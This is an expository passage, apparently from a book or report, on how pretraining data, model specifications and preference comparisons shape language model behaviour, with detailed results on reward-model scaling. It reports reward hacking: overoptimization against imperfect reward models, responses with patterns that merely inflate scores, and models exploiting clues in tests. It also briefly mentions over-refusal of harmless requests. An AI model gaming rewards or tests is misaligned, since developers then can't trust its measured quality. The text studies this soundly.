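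How much this matters depends on the information and on who controls the model. If a document is easy to find with a search engine, a person could read it without the model's help. For a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, this could even be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer could let only trusted researchers connect the model to a specialist database. The model would still need to learn when to refuse, because lacking the knowledge doesn't stop it from giving a wrong answer.

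O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the dangerous facts with false ones. They had a model rewrite scientific papers to include errors, then added these papers to the last part of pretraining. This didn't convincingly improve on filtering, and further training on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting clues in the tests, and that rewriting each paper separately didn't give the models a consistent set of false beliefs.

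### Documents about how to behave, and why

Text can also describe the behaviour a developer wants. Tice and colleagues supplemented the existing training data with documents in which AI systems behave well. This required no new algorithm, and they found only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The method also doesn't obviously need the rest of the text to be filtered.

The best time to add such documents is less clear. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents meant to encourage compassion, notes that Tice and colleagues found them somewhat less effective when added near the end of pretraining. But it also suggests that a model may draw more readily on what it learned last, which would favor adding them late. Doing so is also far cheaper, because a developer can start from a finished base model.

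*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes one way to do this, in which a model expands a short description of a fact, a rule or a motivation into documents of many types for many kinds of reader. Three base models, the largest being GLM-4.5-Air, train on 1 million to 1 billion tokens of these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, before the usual demonstrations and reinforcement learning. A principle that fits in a paragraph may need to be restated many times, as the museum's catalogue number did.

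A document can also give the reasons for a rule, which a preference label can't. Reasons are most useful when no rule covers the case. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described an earlier version of the company's public guidelines for its models as covering every reason for a model to refuse a request. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, puts more weight on judgement in situations that instructions don't address. It organises the guidelines around five values, including minimising harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this value combines firm safety boundaries with attention to the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

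OpenAI is exploring training methods meant to teach models why these principles matter. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, the company acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new guidelines. A model that weighs reasons may reach a conclusion its developer didn't expect, or a user may talk it into one. This risk is presumably why OpenAI has kept some boundaries firm.

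The choice of examples may matter as much as the explanations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that in many of the new examples several considerations all support the same answer, so they don't show what a model should do in a hard case. An example with an obvious answer shows almost nothing about where the boundary lies, however well the document explains it. The LLaMA models that wouldn't say where to shoot a photo had the same problem, because their training examples included many harmful requests and hardly any harmless ones that sounded harmful.

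## Where more comparisons stop helping

More comparisons can stop improving a model for four reasons. The reward model's accuracy may level off as its training set grows. The language model may stop improving, or get worse, because training exploits the reward model's remaining errors. The developer may run out of prompts that teach the model anything new. Or the judges may disagree so much that they have little shared preference to teach.

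### Training too hard against a reward model

Overoptimization means training so hard against an imperfect reward model that true quality levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of them.

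They pushed responses towards high scores from a smaller reward model in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged, samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Either way, the smaller model's score kept climbing while the judge's score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the judge's score followed

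best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25. If the formula still held at d = 5, the chosen responses would be no better than ones picked at random.

Gao and colleagues trace the two constants to two kinds of error. A reward model's score is partly noise, so picking the highest-scoring response favours responses that were scored too high by chance. True quality therefore rises more slowly than the score, which lowers α. The later fall in true quality, which depends on β, probably comes from responses unlike any in the training pairs. If longer answers were always better in those pairs, the reward model may keep favouring length even when it no longer improves the answer.

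More comparisons raised the true score and reduced the damage from overoptimization. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training on four times as many new pairs helped substantially, but repeating the same pairs four times did not.

The timing of label collection also matters. Suppose a developer splits a training run into k stages and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each stage gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the whole run gains βd log k more than a run with one reward model. Gao and colleagues derived this result but didn't test it. It fits the early Pong experiments, in which a program that got all its comparisons at the start sometimes learned to prolong rallies forever.

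Methods that drop the separate reward model, such as DPO, also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true score. A length penalty didn't stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Larger training runs have since shown the same rise and fall. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) trained one model on many tasks with different kinds of reward. On tasks scored by a Bradley–Terry reward model, test results improved until about step 2,100 and then declined. On tasks where a model compared each response with a known correct answer, results improved until about step 2,800. On tasks scored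 by automatic checks, such as running code, results improved throughout. The tasks differed as well as the rewards, so the step counts don't isolate the effect of the reward, but their order is what one would expect if a check is harder to exploit than a learned score.

### What ten times more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues found no equally neat formula for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they find that the attainable gain in true reward grows as

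√min(log M, K)

The number of comparisons and how far the developer lets the model drift both limit how much the model can improve, so increasing one doesn't help when the other is too small.

The proof treats post-training as choosing from a large pool of possible responses. Each response has a true reward drawn independently from the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the pool is relevant to any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The labels give no information about responses that weren't compared, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. A developer can at most find the best of the roughly 2pM relevant responses that appeared in a comparison.

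The best of N draws from a bell curve improves slowly as N grows. On average it is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. For large N, its average distance above the mean is close to σ√(2 log N), where σ is the standard deviation. This formula gives the part of the law that depends on M.

The part that depends on K comes from the cost of moving the average. Raising the average reward by δ requires a KL divergence of at least δ²/(2σ²), so a limit of K allows a rise of at most σ√(2K). Together the two parts give

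gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

A developer can come close to this bound by taking about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair, which ranks all the responses using no more than M comparisons. Because log √(2M) is half of log 2M, the best response falls short of the bound by a factor of only about √2 for large M. Random mistakes in the labels change the constant in the law but not its form.

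Additional comparisons bring smaller improvements because responses much better than the best one found so far become rarer. Each new label can still be as informative as the last.

| Comparisons | √log M | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.63 | |
| 10,000 | 3.03 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 3.39 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.72 | 10% |

Doubling the value reached with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons (1,000⁴). These figures are based on √log M as the whole gain, but the curves that Aouad and colleagues fit to their data also include a constant, so the percentages in a real experiment would differ.

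In the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model acted as the judge. The training data came from 1,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, with 300 pairs of sampled responses for each. Reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each trained model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and its result was the highest average score the judge gave its picks at any number of samples.

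| Curve fitted to the peak scores (0.6-billion-parameter model) | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

R² is the share of the variation that the curve accounts for. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M, but they hardly distinguish √log M from log M. Log M fits slightly better when the smallest model is trained on noisy labels, but √log M fits better for the two larger models. The choice matters for much bigger datasets, because going from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million would raise √log M by 17 per cent and log M by 37 per cent.

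The test has several limitations. The judge was a model with fixed preferences, and the optimisation selected or reweighted samples rather than training a language model. The number of comparisons grew only by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, with 300 pairs for each, so some of the gain may come from the greater variety of prompts. The law concerns finding a good response to each prompt, so it doesn't remove the loss that Zhao and colleagues proved for a model that has to apply one habit to many prompts.

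### Fifteen million forum votes

The true score in that test was a single number for general quality. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured separate properties in *WorldPM*, using far more data. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, treating the answer with more net votes as the winner. They tracked the models' loss on 12 test sets as the number of pairs grew.

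| What the reward model had to prefer | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer without planted errors or irrelevant content | Improved | Improved | Improved |
| The correct answer (mathematics, code, knowledge, exact instructions) | No improvement | Improved on some tests, worsened on others | Improved on all |
| The answer that people or GPT-4 liked better | No trend | No trend | No trend |

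Flaw detection improved as a power law in the number of votes, so a developer who measured only this would want to keep collecting them. Measuring only human approval would have led the developer to stop early.

Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains the flat results in the last row. Early in training, the 72-billion-parameter model relied heavily on length. It was right on 82 per cent of the validation pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57 per cent of those in which the shorter answer had won. More data improved its accuracy when the shorter answer had won, without reducing it when the longer one had. As the model relied less on length, it would have lost points on any test whose judges still favoured long answers.

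To check this, Wang and colleagues controlled for length and Markdown. This changed the results substantially on votes from Chatbot Arena and on GPT-4's labels, so style does distort those tests. It made almost no difference on HelpSteer2, which trained annotators had labelled under strict rules, and results there were also flat. Even after the correction, more training data did not improve performance on the subjective tests. Style can therefore explain only part of the result, and Wang and colleagues call the lack of improvement an open question. They suspect that Stack Exchange voters and the tests' judges also differ in other tastes.

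Training on the forum votes still helped prepare the model for other comparisons. Wang and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter model on three other preference datasets, with and without training it on the forum votes first. The table shows results for the smallest and largest datasets.

| Later training set | Test | Without forum votes | With forum votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 pairs | Choices of Chatbot Arena users | 64.8% | 66.7% |
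| 7,000 pairs | Correct mathematics answers | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| 800,000 pairs | Choices of Chatbot Arena users | 68.1% | 68.9% |
| 800,000 pairs | Correct mathematics answers | 79.4% | 83.0% |

The gains were larger for correctness than for taste, and larger when the later training set was small.

The best amount of data also depended on how Wang and colleagues used the reward model. When they used it to pick the best of 256 responses, the chosen responses scored highest on AlpacaEval after the model had trained on 600,000 pairs, but on Arena-Hard they kept improving until 10 million. Arena-Hard's judge, unlike AlpacaEval's, is given instructions that call for concise answers. *Olmo 3* similarly reports that scores on different kinds of tasks peaked at different numbers of DPO pairs. It also reports that limiting length during DPO lowered benchmark scores at that stage but produced a better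 model after reinforcement learning, so the score right after preference training may be a poor guide to when to stop.

### Better pairs instead of more

In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 kinds of public source and kept 26 million after checking. People verified a small set of labels. Language models then judged other pairs, using similar verified pairs as examples, and reward models helped filter the rest.

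Checking the pairs mattered more than adding more of them. In a trial with an early version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve on a reward model trained on the small starting set. Adding checked pairs kept raising the average score. About 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8 per cent of that version, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues got further gains by reversing the labels on pairs they had rejected.

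They also tested what the human annotators needed.

| Material available to annotators | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new pairs (starting point) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a way to run code | 74.2 |

When Liu and colleagues trained on the three groups of pairs without new labels, the results differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided judges may not be real. The 3.2-point gain from judges with tools is much more likely to be real. Those judges had to look up facts and test code, so their labels depended less on how an answer looked.

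The new reward model scored 85 per cent at picking the factually correct answer, compared with 70 per cent for an earlier Skywork reward model of the same size. Scores also rose from 43 to 66 per cent on following precise instructions and from 63 to 78 per cent in mathematics. The safety score rose only from 93 to 97 per cent, since there was little left to gain. On JudgeBench, another test of picking correct answers, the 8-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's o3-mini on knowledge (77 per cent to 68) but lost on reasoning (76 to 90).

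It also reached 77 per cent at predicting the choices of Chatbot Arena users, well above Wang and colleagues' results on the same benchmark. Scores on that test could therefore still improve when forum votes stopped helping. But the public sources may include votes from the same website, so some of the advantage could come from training on its users' preferences.

The source of the pairs made a difference before any checking. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of several forums, then tested it on comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. The model scored 77 per cent when trained on Stack Exchange pairs, 75 when trained on pairs from the site's mathematics board alone, and 60 when trained on Reddit pairs.

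Searching for extreme pairs can also backfire. A common method samples several responses from the model in training, scores them with a reward model, and pairs the best with the worst for DPO. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) raised the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 fluctuated or fell, even though the chosen responses had higher rewards. The number of pairs stayed the same, so the cause was the choice of which responses to pair.

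Xiao and colleagues got better results with a rejected response about two standard deviations below the mean than with the worst response. The worst of 200 draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the less extreme choice raised the length-adjusted win rate to 48.2 per cent, about three points above the usual method. Pairs only one standard deviation apart did much worse, at 34.6 per cent. The best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues read as a sign of overfitting. Their practical version pairs the best of all the samples with the worst of five random ones. With this version, more samples helped up to a point.

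### Running out of useful prompts

A developer can use a reward model on prompts that no judge has seen, so adding prompts for reinforcement learning requires no new judgments. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that extra prompts were more useful for training the reward model than for training the language model. The paper's reward models learned mathematics from solutions marked right or wrong. For a training set of a given size, more questions with fewer solutions each worked better than the reverse.

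When Hou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on more than 200,000 prompts, its reward rose steadily, but its test results in mathematics and coding soon levelled off. Larger language models gained less from the same reward model, with the average gain on reasoning tests falling from 4.4 points at 9 billion parameters to 1.9 at 200 billion. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model are responsible, though larger models also began with fewer mistakes to correct.

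Shen and colleagues found the same limit when they added 5 million new prompts to an original million and saw no improvement. The reward model scored the new response above a reference response for about 90 per cent of the added prompts. These scores looked too high, because for most subjects the reference was already the best of several samples. The researchers read the responses and found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references and contained patterns that merely inflated the score.

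They then kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts, on which the model had more to learn and fewer ways to raise its score without answering better. Adding these to the original million prompts let a 25-billion-parameter model keep improving after ordinary training had levelled off. Keeping 20 or 50 per cent of the new prompts instead lowered performance again. The selection also raised a 150-billion-parameter model's average test score from 34.0 to 35.1.

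This shows that a reward model can be too inaccurate to make use of more prompts. It doesn't show that extra labels are useless, since none of this required more comparisons. Fresh labels on the responses the reward model scored too highly might have helped, but Shen and colleagues report that repeated rounds of feedback don't fully solve the problem. The language model's responses also become less varied over a training run, which leaves fewer differences for a judge to compare.

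### When judges disagree

Developers often treat the rate at which two judges agree as the highest score a reward model could get. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) does this for 5,651 pairs of research reports, each labelled by three experts. Any two experts agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, and the paper's model matched their labels 65.7 per cent of the time. The model is close to the limit by this measure, but whether it could improve much further depends on why the experts disagreed.

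Suppose that every pair has a better report and that each expert independently identifies it with probability r. Two experts then agree with probability

r² + (1 − r)²

Agreement of 71.4 per cent implies that r is about 83 per cent. A model that had learned the consensus perfectly would match a single expert 83 per cent of the time and the majority of three experts 92 per cent of the time, so it could do much better than 71.4. (By the same formula, two judges who each match the consensus 70 per cent of the time agree with each other only 58 per cent of the time.)

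Suppose instead that the experts always agree on 43 per cent of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. They would again agree 71.4 per cent of the time, but no model could agree with them more often than that. Both accounts predict unanimous labels on 57 per cent of pairs, close to the 57.8 per cent reported, so we can't tell from these figures which is right.

*TripScore* (2025), a paper on travel plans, assumes that disagreements are mistakes. Its annotators agreed 71.7 per cent of the time when choosing among three verdicts, which under that assumption implies that each was right about 84 per cent of the time. All three annotators should then agree in about 59 per cent of cases, and they did. This is weak evidence for the assumption, though, because if annotators had instead chosen at random on some of the plans, all three would be expected to agree in 58 to 62 per cent of cases.

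Taste probably accounts for some of the disagreement about research reports. The experts' agreement was 0.50 on law and regulation but only 0.35 on the arts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports a related pattern in reward models. One model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.25 over 500 pairs, but at only 0.11 over the 325 pairs on which people disagreed most.

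Asking about one property at a time can help. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had panels of five professional designers compare computer-generated graphics on separate criteria. The designers agreed roughly twice as much about typography and the accuracy of the layout as about colour harmony. A single designer matched the panel's majority 74 per cent of the time, while a small model trained on the designers' choices matched it 61 per cent of the time, so even here the designers' disagreement was not yet the main limit.

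More labels can average out judges' mistakes, but they can't resolve disagreements that come from different tastes. A developer could try to tell mistakes from differences in taste by showing the same judges the same pairs some weeks later. A judge who made a mistake will often change their answer, while one with a different taste will usually repeat it. If the disagreements are mostly about taste, the developer has to decide whose preference the model should follow, or let it adapt to each user.
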